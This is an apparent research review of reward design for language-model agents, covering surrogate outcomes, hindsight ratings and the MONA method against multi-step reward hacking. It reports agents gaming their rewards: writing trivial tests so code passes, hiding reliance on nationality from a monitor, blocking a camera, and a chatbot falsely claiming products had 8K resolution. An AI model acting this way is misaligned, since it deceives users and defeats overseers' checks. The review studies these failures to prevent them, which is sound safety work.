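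Giving step rewards a weight of zero did badly where researchers tried it. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) rewarded models for matching a reference line of reasoning in logic problems. When only the final answer counted, training made the models worse than before at abductive problems, in which they infer an explanation from the facts. A weight of 0.2 on the reasoning reward was enough to prevent this. In *EIBench*, removing the reward for each turn reduced the average score from +22.4 to −4.9.

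The best weight does not carry over from one system to another, and a weight means little without the scale and normalisation of the rewards it applies to. For search agents in *OASES* (2026), the best weight was 0.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. In *EIBench* it was between 10 and 15, and 20 was too high. These weights are larger because the process rewards in *EIBench* are small compared with the outcome advantage and need a weight of about 10 to have a comparable effect. The method also subtracts an average from the process rewards, so that they mainly move credit between turns and leave the comparison of outcomes intact.

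Across these sweeps, a moderate process weight tends to produce better final results than a very high one. Most of the sweeps cover only one or two small models, and the differences between neighbouring weights are often no larger than the expected variation between runs.

### The case for outcome-only training

The main argument for using only the final reward is that it is usually what the designer wants. A process reward adds a second objective that can conflict with it, as Liu and colleagues' dense rewards did.

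Making better use of the same final reward can also improve results more than adding new rewards. Liu and colleagues found that replacing GRPO with GiGPO raised the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld by almost 20 points, while adding RSPO to GRPO raised it by less than 6. On WebShop, adding RSPO helped more, with a gain of 5.5 points compared with 2.3 for GiGPO. Xu and colleagues kept the single final reward and added terms that keep the randomness of the model's choices steady during training. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this raised PPO's success rate from 38.4 to 96.8 per cent, but GRPO started at 81.6 per cent and gained only about two points.

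Outcome rewards can also give a misleading picture of progress. When the Klear Team trained a model on software repairs, the reward jumped after about one pass through the training tasks, and performance on other tasks began to fall at the same point.

A more serious objection is that an agent can learn to succeed eventually without learning to act well at each step. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a model's next actions in identical situations before and after GRPO training. The trained model chose better than the untrained one in only 46.8 per cent of situations in a programming task and 42.8 per cent in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. Right after a mistake, it chose better in about two-thirds of situations in both tasks. During training on the programming task, the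 reward for complete attempts rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10.

Some of this decline may come from how Zhu and colleagues measured quality. In FrozenLake, their measure used a discount factor of 0.95, which favours quick routes, while the training reward was the same for quick and slow successes. In the programming task, they scored each step by the share of tests its code passed, so a draft that exposes a problem scores badly even if it helps later.

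The decline still matters when few turns are available. The table shows the share of programming problems that a model with 8 billion parameters solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Share of the full turn budget | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with varied budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| 75% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| 100% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

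GRPO improved the model by almost 10 points with the full budget, but with a quarter of that budget, the trained model did 11 points worse than the untrained one. With the smaller budget, the trained agent resembles an over-patient one, because it relies on later turns to repair its mistakes and runs out of turns before it can.

Process signals could correct this, and they did in FrozenLake. With a quarter of the turns, a model with 4 billion parameters succeeded in 28.7 per cent of tasks after GRPO training and in about 38 per cent after training with GiGPO or PPO, which assign credit more finely. Rewards based on the exact value of each action also helped, but Zhu and colleagues could calculate these values only because the game is small. On a tool-use benchmark without such values, GiGPO and PPO scored 3.4 and 4.2 per cent on the short budget, little better than GRPO's 2.5 per cent.

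The best defence of outcome-only training is therefore to change when the final reward is available. Zhu and colleagues do this with BudgetMix, which draws a different turn budget for each group of attempts, tells the agent the budget, and gives no reward if the agent runs out of turns. If the budgets range from 1 to 10 turns, an agent that finishes in three turns earns the reward under eight of them, and one that needs nine turns earns it under only two. For an agent that ignored the budget, this would work like a discount that falls linearly with the number of turns. An agent that accounts for the budget can hurry when it has few turns and still use all of them when it has many, which a fixed discount factor would discourage.

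Across four tasks, two model sizes and three algorithms, BudgetMix raised success by an average of 7.5 points when agents were allowed a quarter of the turns, and by about 1 point when they were allowed all of them. In the programming task, it also stopped the decline in the quality of individual steps. It does not help an agent that never succeeds, since a tighter budget makes success even less likely. Such an agent needs partial credit, and the SWE-Gym results suggest basing it on a more detailed check of the result, where one exists, before trying a model's ratings of the steps.

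## Can immediate user reactions stand in for outcomes that come much later?

When an agent repairs software, the repair can be tested within minutes. A podcast service that wants listeners to stay for months gets clicks at once, but learns only much later who stayed. An assistant that helps someone choose a television may get a good rating but no feedback on whether the television suited the buyer. Waiting for the late outcome slows learning, so designers often reward the system for a surrogate, an early measure that predicts the late outcome. Medical researchers do the same when they measure cholesterol instead of waiting to see who develops heart disease.

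### When a surrogate is valid

A common method combines several early measures into a surrogate index, which is the average late outcome of past users with the same early measures and background. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions under which the index gives the correct average effect of a new design:

- Users with the same background get the old or new design at random.
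- Among users with the same early measures and background, the design makes no further difference to the late outcome (surrogacy).
- Early measures predict the late outcome in the experiment just as they did in the past data (comparability).

Suppose a news app wants its users to stay for 60 days. In past data, half of the users click on an article in their first week. Of those who click, 60 per cent stay, compared with 20 per cent of the others, so 40 per cent stay overall. The app then tries sensational headlines, and 70 per cent of users click. The index predicts that 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 per cent will stay. But if the articles disappoint people and only 45 per cent of those who click stay, while the rate for the others remains 20 per cent, the true figure is 37.5 per cent. Surrogacy fails because the headlines affect retention in a way that clicks don't measure, so the app rewards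 a change that lowers retention.

The index can also fail when the new headlines disappoint nobody. Suppose clicking has no effect on retention, but keen users both click more and stay longer. If the new headlines attract clicks from less keen users, the index still predicts 48 per cent retention, but actual retention stays at 40 per cent. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding makes estimates too high, and that short-term engagement can then rise while long-term retention falls.

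A designer who only has to choose between actions can accept some bias. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) shows that the index still picks the best action for each type of user if it gets the sign of every difference between actions right. Predicting a gain of 8 points when the true gain is 3 doesn't affect the choice, but predicting a gain when the true effect is a loss can lead to the wrong action.

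### How often early and late effects disagree

For most changes to online services, the early and late effects are in the same direction. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that reversals are rare. In 200 experiments at Netflix, deciding whether to launch a change after two weeks of data would have given the same answer as deciding after two months 95 per cent of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate for a long-term outcome, which is the early value of the same measure.

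The exceptions tend to involve pricing, aggressive charging in games, and the quality of content.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality rules, including those against clickbait, for some users | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
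| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

In each case, early engagement would have favoured the wrong design. Comparing results at two weeks and two months could also miss a reversal as slow as Facebook's. Public evidence could understate or overstate how common such reversals are, because companies run few long experiments and reversals are more interesting to publish.

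Past experiments in which the surrogate agreed with the later outcome are also weaker evidence once a system trains on the surrogate, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. One participant described a service where engagement after seven days predicted engagement after 60. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending a notification every seven days, but the figure would then stop being a useful predictor.

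### Discounts at a newspaper

Yang and colleagues tested a surrogate against the real outcome at *The Boston Globe*, where they studied which subscribers should get a discount. Their first experiment included about 45,000 digital subscribers, 806 of whom received a discount from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The discount cost the newspaper about $15.50 for each recipient who would have paid full price, so it would pay off only if it prevented enough cancellations.

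After 18 months, policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform offering no discounts. Policies trained on a surrogate index, which predicted 18-month revenue from early revenue and reading habits, did better whenever the index used at least two months of data. One month was too short because the discount was still running, so nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price.

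With six months of data, the index-based policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than one trained on actual 18-month revenue. The 95 per cent interval ran from $24 less to $5 more, so the experiment ruled out a large loss but not a moderate one. An index built from early revenue alone did about as well as one that included reading habits, though the estimates were imprecise. This suggests the gain came mainly from learning how early revenue relates to later revenue.

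Yang and colleagues estimate that the policies from this and a second experiment would add $4 million to $5 million in revenue over three years. That figure is less certain than the 18-month comparison because it uses revenue predicted by the index.

### Podcasts that people keep listening to

Spotify found a larger difference between early and late rewards. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, note that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. Their system therefore estimates both the chance that a user tries a show and how much later listening that would add. Suppose 30 per cent of users would try one show, adding ten minutes of later listening each, and 10 per cent would try another, adding 60 minutes each. Three times as many users would try the first show, but recommending the second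 would add an average of six minutes per user instead of three.

In one experiment, the new system increased affected users' listening from recommendations by 81 per cent over 60 days. Total listening may have risen much less, because people also find podcasts in other ways, but a larger experiment found significant improvements across the whole app.

Learning directly from total listening would have been very difficult. Maystre and colleagues compare it to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. By predicting future listening only for the recommended show, they reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 in offline tests. They note that earlier recommendation systems used discount factors of 0.4 for news and 0.9 for products. These give effective horizons of fewer than two recommendations for news and ten for products, far too short for a habit that takes months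 to form.

New podcasts have no 60-day record. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that uses early signals while it waits for long-term outcomes. It forecasts each show's 60-day engagement from data on older shows, then updates the forecast as daily listening data arrive. It also tracks how uncertain each forecast is, so it keeps trying shows that might still turn out well. Real outcomes gradually replace the predictions, which limits how long a misleading early signal can do damage. The results of an experiment at Spotify favoured the method, and the service now uses it.

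### Giving the early outcome its own weight

In these experiments, early outcomes mattered mostly as predictors, but they can also matter in themselves. Someone in a job-training programme may lose income now and earn more later. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*, warn that concentrating on the later gain can ignore how much hardship people can bear in the meantime. Their policy π decides whom to treat, and its objective is

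V(π; s) + λV(π; y)

Here V(π; s) is the average short-term outcome under the policy, V(π; y) is the average long-term outcome, and λ is the weight on the long-term outcome. The best policy treats a person if the short-term effect plus λ times the long-term effect is at least zero. If training costs someone $2,000 now and brings $1,500 later, the policy enrols them only if λ is at least 1.33. At λ = 10, it would also enrol someone who loses $10,000 now to gain $1,000 later. A designer can instead maximise the average long-term outcome while keeping the average short-term outcome at or above a minimum, although individuals can still fall below it.

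Some long-term outcomes are missing, often because people drop out when their early results are poor. Wu, Shen and colleagues identify both averages under two assumptions. First, among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment must be unrelated to potential outcomes, and everyone must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Second, among people with the same characteristics, treatment and short-term outcome, whether the long-term outcome is missing must not depend on its value, and everyone must have some chance of having it observed. The second assumption fails if, for example, people stop answering surveys because they later lose their jobs.

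Under these assumptions, the method doesn't need surrogacy, because it uses late outcomes observed under each treatment. In the news app, follow-up data could show that only 45 per cent of users who clicked on sensational headlines stayed. The early outcome then helps to fill in missing late outcomes, even if it doesn't capture the treatment's whole effect.

The researchers tested the method on real people's characteristics paired with simulated long-term outcomes. The combined objective did best on the sum of the two outcomes in data on 2,570 people from a job-training study, with 10 per cent of the long-term outcomes missing.

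| Training objective | Short-term reward | Long-term reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short term only | 1,698.0 | 1,147.3 | 2,845.4 |
| Long term only | 1,605.8 | 1,260.4 | 2,866.2 |
| Both, equally weighted | 1,657.2 | 1,238.1 | 2,895.4 |

The combined objective beat long-term training by only 1 per cent on the measure it was designed to maximise. On data from a video service, its reported lead over short-term training was about 0.1 per cent. In those results, the short-term and long-term rewards add up to slightly more for the policy trained only on the long term, so it is unclear which of the two did better.

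The simulation also breaks the method's second assumption. It removes the late outcomes of the people with the highest combined score for characteristics and short-term outcome, so those late outcomes have no chance of being observed. The results therefore only weakly support the idea of balancing the two outcomes. They also do not show which value of λ is right, and choosing one still requires a judgement about whose present losses are worth which future gains.

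### A sparse final reward in repeated auctions

In *Learning to Bid Long-Term*, Tan, Khalili and Karl (2022) studied a setting where the late reward always arrives, but only once per game. Six simulated bidders compete in 150 rounds. Winning gives an immediate payoff but ties up the bidder's resources for a while, so a win now can prevent a better win later. At the end of the game, agents with a long-term algorithm receive an extra reward, which was initially their total payoff over the game.

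Two bidders used a short-term algorithm that learns from the payoff in each round. Two used a long-term algorithm with a curiosity bonus for reaching situations they predicted badly. The other two used DRACO2, which adds a network that uses the final reward to learn how much weight to give each earlier payoff. Both long-term algorithms earned more than the short-term one, and DRACO2 earned the most, at the other bidders' expense.

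The final reward is the sum of the payoffs, so it adds no information about what the designer wants. The advantage must therefore come from how the agents learn, and the curiosity bonus may explain part of it.

When all six bidders used DRACO2, only four reached the highest payoff. Tan and colleagues then replaced the final reward with a fairness index, which is 1 when all bidders receive equal payments and 1/6 when one receives everything. All six earned more, even though their final reward no longer measured their own earnings, probably because the new reward made every rival less aggressive. A single bidder trained for fairness might not benefit if the others were still selfish.

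### Rewarding a reply for the conversation that follows

Developers often train chat assistants on ratings of single replies. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this discourages clarifying questions, because a question doesn't help until the user answers it. Its method instead rewards a reply for the expected quality of the whole conversation. To estimate this, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward combines success at the task, a penalty for length and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

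In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code based on several wrong guesses, and another asks what the user wants. A model that scores immediate helpfulness rates the code higher. A measure of task success gives both replies zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. The question earns a clearly higher reward only when the reward takes into account simulated later turns of the conversation. In tests on document writing, rewards that looked ahead generally worked better than immediate ones, and looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation.

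The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. One version raised the share of correct mathematics answers from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent and the pass rate of its code from 11 to 13 per cent. The mathematics set has only 200 problems, so the gain there is at most eight more correct answers.

A study with 201 people gives better evidence that CollabLLM helps users. They wrote documents with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time spent by 10.4 per cent.

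The model can also ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it failed to answer directly in 28 per cent of the clear cases, up from 10 per cent, where clarification had no later benefit.

### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Looking ahead to the end of a conversation doesn't help if the user discovers a problem only afterwards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a shopping chatbot. Each customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. Only the chatbot can see the product details, so the customer has to ask about them.

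The researchers measured how good each decision was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its replies. Liang and colleagues replaced the human judges with a larger language model, which in the standard version rated the chatbot at the end of the conversation. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer rated the chatbot only after making a decision and learning whether the product met the requirement.

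When trained on immediate ratings, one 7-billion-parameter chatbot reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the real value of its customers' decisions was −0.71. When trained on ratings given with hindsight, its average rating was only 0.41, but the value of the decisions rose to 0.18. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution.

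The researchers then tested 8-billion-parameter chatbots on 200 people, who rated them before and after learning the outcome. Ratings ran from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Immediate ratings (RLHF) | Hindsight ratings (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so a service that collected only immediate ratings would have missed the difference in outcomes. The early rating was a poor surrogate for the later outcome because the chatbot could raise it by creating false expectations. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, but the gap was large.

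### Can an assistant exploit a simulated future?

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome is harder to manipulate than a customer's expectations, because the simulator can predict the result of a purchase without seeing what the chatbot said. Falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution may persuade the customer to buy it, but the simulated television will still lack that resolution. The chatbot therefore has no incentive to distort the prediction, even if the simulator makes mistakes. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, smaller model, the value of decisions fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

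This argument rules out deceiving the simulator, but not taking advantage of its existing errors. Suppose it correctly values one product at 0.8 but values another at 0.9 when it is worth 0.3. The chatbot can't change this error, but it gets a higher reward by steering customers to the second product. Such errors are fairly unlikely in the shopping task, where a list of features determines whether a product meets the requirement. They are harder to avoid in health or career advice, where the simulator has to predict years of consequences.

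A simulation can also be accurate but incomplete. In the human study, buyers learned only whether the product met their requirement, and people who bought nothing learned nothing more. Training a chatbot on ratings from people with only this information would give it little reason to mention a cheaper suitable product, or to correct a customer who wrongly believed that no product was suitable.

CollabLLM is more exposed to manipulation, because its simulated user reads the replies and another model rates the conversation. An assistant could learn habits that raise its ratings more than they help people. In document writing, its interactivity score rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, while the similarity of the finished text to the target rose only from 35.0 to 36.8. Real users preferred the assistant, so it had learned more than how to score well in simulation. However, some complained that it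 asked for information they had already given.

Sigerson and colleagues recommend checking surrogates against at least a few long experiments, and the same check would work for simulators. A service could follow some real users until the late outcome is known and compare it with the simulated one. Training on real outcomes would remove the simulator's errors, but it would also reward a system for influencing what people do later, which is one argument against outcome-based rewards.

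## Can short-horizon training prevent multi-step reward hacking?

An agent trained on real outcomes has a reason to influence both those outcomes and the people and instruments that measure them. Influencing the measurement usually takes several steps, because the agent has to weaken the check before it can collect the reward. An agent that optimises one step ahead gets no reward for weakening the check. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used this idea to build a training method called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It deliberately makes the agent short-sighted and replaces the missing foresight with an overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model.

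### One step of optimisation plus a forecast

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are each necessary but not sufficient for that return. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to, so a step may be one move on a grid or a whole computer program.

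In state s, an ordinary agent picks the action a that maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

r(s, a) + γV(s′)

An agent trained with MONA maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. This amounts to training with γ = 0 on a reward that contains a forecast, as in the heuristic method of Cheng and colleagues at λ = 0. Unlike in that method, the forecast must not depend on what happens after the action.

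Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that has to pass them. The agent's reward for the tests is a grader's score multiplied by a weight of 0.1, and its reward for the program is the fraction of those tests it passes. The figures below are invented, but the weights match those in one of the paper's experiments.

| Strategy | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
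|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Easy tests | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Ordinary training compares total rewards, which teaches the agent to write easy tests. Under MONA, the agent learns to write thorough tests because training compares only the first-step rewards, 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.07 for easy ones. The grader only has to score easy tests slightly lower, even if it doesn't understand how they would increase reward later.

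The table also shows why process rewards alone are not enough. The ordinary agent receives the same reward for its tests, but the larger reward at the next step outweighs it. In the discussion of a blog post on MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah treat the source of the reward and its spread through time as separate choices. A designer can reward each step of a process and still let later rewards reinforce earlier actions. MONA prevents this reinforcement.

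### The incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, whose arrows show what affects what, to prove a result about incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if its action can affect its objective through that quantity.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can affect every later state, and every later reward counts towards the objective. The agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, including the state of the equipment that produces those rewards. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but those states no longer affect the objective for that action. As a result, the agent has a control incentive only over the state that its action directly affects, the immediate reward and the approval.

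The theorem leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. It also concerns only what training rewards, so it does not guarantee how the trained agent will behave. If every step of a multi-step hack happens to look good to the overseer, training reinforces the hack. An agent might also acquire long-term aims that its training never rewarded.

### Easy tests for one's own code

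In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests and then code. The model was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. A second copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention whether the tests covered the problem well. The researchers used the same rewards for both training methods and ran each method ten times.

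The ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on held-out tests that it had not written. One problem was to sort a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. Both agents tried such strategies during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

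The result depends partly on the grader. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, and objected that an easy test can be just as correct as a thorough one. If both earned the same score, MONA would give the agent no reason to avoid easy tests. Lindner replied that the model would probably not start out writing trivial tests, and that the grader seemed to favour broader tests without being told to. The experiment shows that a slight, imperfect preference for good tests can be enough. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment does not show what happens when the overseer has no such preference.

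The coding task also allowed a single-step hack. The agent could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. MONA does not remove the reward for this, so the researchers discouraged it with a penalty of 0.002 per character of code. Ten special cases of 30 characters each would lower the reward by 0.6.

### Loan decisions under a monitor

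The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent first summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor, again a language model, penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

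The ordinary agent scored well above this limit, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. To find out why, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change. A monitor's failure to find violations is therefore weak evidence that an agent is ignoring forbidden information, at least when ignoring it reduces the agent's reward.

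The monitor's penalty probably had little effect on what the agents learned. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the results were much the same. They attribute this to the model's tendency to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that later rewards can create a hidden dependence on nationality than that the penalty taught the agent to hide it.

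The experiment also made the summary easy to write. MONA gave the agent no reward for including useful facts, only a penalty for mentioning nationality. But each application held only about five to ten relevant facts, and the agent could repeat them because the summary had no length limit. Lindner told Filan he would expect worse decisions with long applications and short summaries. The overseer would then also have to judge whether a summary contained the facts needed for a later decision.

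### Blocking the camera

In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, the agent pushes boxes into a hole monitored by a camera. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in. However, each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can then score more than once. Each step subtracts 0.01. If the intended behaviour takes six steps, it earns 0.94, while a hack that takes 20 steps and gets two boxes into the hole earns 1.80. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.50, half the reward for the second box.

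To produce the approval, the researchers trained a separate policy on a correct reward that the MONA agent never saw, then calculated that policy's expected future return from each state. Blocking the camera does not raise this forecast, because the separate policy would still put in only one box. The agent then used exact planning over horizons of one to 50 steps, with the forecast replacing the rewards beyond that horizon. A one-step horizon is MONA, and a 50-step horizon is ordinary reinforcement learning.

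With a one-step horizon and an accurate forecast, the agent pushed in one box. At longer horizons it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack yielded reward soonest, and eventually from all of them. The researchers also added random noise to the forecast. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably, but it still did so without hacking over a range of horizons, which Lindner described to Filan as roughly 5 to 15 steps. More noise raised the lower end of this range but hardly changed the upper end, which depends on how many steps the hack takes to yield reward.

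Jiang and colleagues found the reverse for an agent with an inaccurate model of its environment. In Camera Dropbox, the model is exact but the forecast has errors, so planning further ahead helps by making the agent less dependent on the forecast. A designer whose agent has both problems can't tell from either result alone whether to lengthen or shorten the horizon.

Making the hack harder also widened the range of safe horizons. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could plan further ahead without blocking it. In practice, a designer doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and has to guess cautiously.

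As in the hazard fork, looking somewhat further ahead can make an agent choose worse. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths. The first gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts one step or all three takes the first path, but one that counts two steps takes the second. They therefore could not prove a general rule that less foresight means less hacking, or less reward.

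MONA might also reduce hacking simply because the agent never tries the hack. To test this, the researchers started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as learning the task from scratch. They showed only the best of three runs, but the other two looked similar. This result supports the theorem's explanation that MONA removes the reward for setting up a hack.

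### Approval from simulated outcomes

An overseer could make better forecasts by simulating what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but its summaries again led to decisions that depended on nationality.

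The simulation had moved the later reward into the current step. Because the decision-maker was fixed, the agent could not coordinate with its future self, but it could still learn which summaries led the fixed model to the rewarded decision. An overseer who judges each action only after seeing the whole attempt would have the same problem, because every step that contributed to a successful hack would earn approval.

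Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether it would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can follow only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Whether it looks useful if the agent continues | The action may only look useful |
| Whether a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, expects it to lead to a high reward | The forecaster may foresee the reward but not the hack behind it |
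| What happens when the overseer continues in a simulation | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| What happens when the agent continues in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation earns approval |
| What happens when the agent continues in the real environment | The incentives are those of ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases, and used it for the main coding and loan experiments. The Camera Dropbox forecast was also a calculation of what a fixed policy would go on to achieve. It was safe there because that policy would never push in a second box, whatever the agent did first. The risk of using a simulated outcome therefore depends on whether the agent can steer the simulated decision-maker.

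The argument for hindsight ratings starts from the opposite problem, reward hacking in a single step. The immediate ratings of Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot were forecasts, and the chatbot could inflate them with a false claim, so hindsight ratings worked better. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep the forecast and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the overseer better tools for checking claims.

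The two results are compatible. In the shopping task, the chatbot's writing could not change whether a product was suitable, but in the loan task, the agent's summary could influence the decision that was scored, and the reward favoured using nationality. Hindsight helps when the agent cannot affect how the outcome is measured and the measure matches what the designer wants. If either condition fails, hindsight can reward the hack that MONA is meant to prevent.

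Even when an overseer forecasts without simulation, the later reward can still influence what they approve. Filan pointed out that the danger arises when an overseer foresees that an action will lead to a high reward, but not that the reward will come from a hack, and so approves the action. For example, an agent might propose handing a task to a company or a computer program that is very good at meeting targets. The overseer could correctly predict that it will meet the target without foreseeing that its methods would be unacceptable. An overseer who foresees neither the reward nor the hack won't approve the action for its later reward, and one who foresees both will disapprove. Lindner agreed that foreseeing only the reward would defeat MONA, but thought that overseers would more often foresee both or neither.

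### A learned overseer

The forecast in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, which a designer would not have in practice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with a learned overseer. Two simple classifiers used recorded examples to estimate the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the probability that it would lead to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The table compares Heath's best run with the results the original team released.

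| Measure | Ordinary training | MONA, exact forecast | MONA, learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The first two columns confirm what the original data contain, but they do not come from new training runs. In the third column, the agent never hacked, but it failed at the task in about 88 per cent of episodes. Heath tried several versions of the learned overseer, with at most 3,072 training steps each, and saw no strong return of hacking in any of them.

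Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The learned overseer may have prevented hacking, or its signal may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. The runs were also less than a third of one per cent as long as the original ones, and most settings had only one run. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run ordinary training and MONA with the exact forecast for equally few steps in the same set-up. If ordinary training also failed to hack within 1,536 steps, the zero in the third column would not be evidence that the overseer prevented hacking.

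Longer runs would still test only part of what MONA is meant to do. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for overseers who cannot recognise a hack, but one of Heath's classifiers was trained on labelled examples of hacking. A better test would use an overseer trained only on good and bad attempts at the intended task.

### Strategies the overseer cannot foresee

An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that work for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA. This would be a pure loss in Go, where the rules define winning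 exactly. When the reward is flawed, though, the overseer cannot tell whether a strategy that nobody understands is brilliant or a hack.

The loss may be smaller than this example suggests. Filan notes that Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Many of the surprising opening moves that Go programs found also make sense to a player who looks about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200. People can often judge ideas they would not have come up with, and Lindner gives research proposals as another example. Filan suggests measuring the effect by training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement and seeing how far it surpasses that player.

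There is some theoretical reason to expect a MONA agent to do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected return when an expert takes over after the action, a perfectly optimised MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert from every state. This is because the agent can pick an action better than the expert's own at each step, whereas imitating the expert could only match the expert's return. If the approval instead reflects the best possible continuation, the agent's policy is optimal. But both results concern the measured return, so neither corrects for a flaw in the reward.

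The coding and loan experiments are consistent with this, since the MONA agents' scores on the intended task rose during training. In the loan task, the agent and the monitor started as the same model, so the agent improved without a stronger overseer. But it also learned from rewards for its final decisions, not just from approval.

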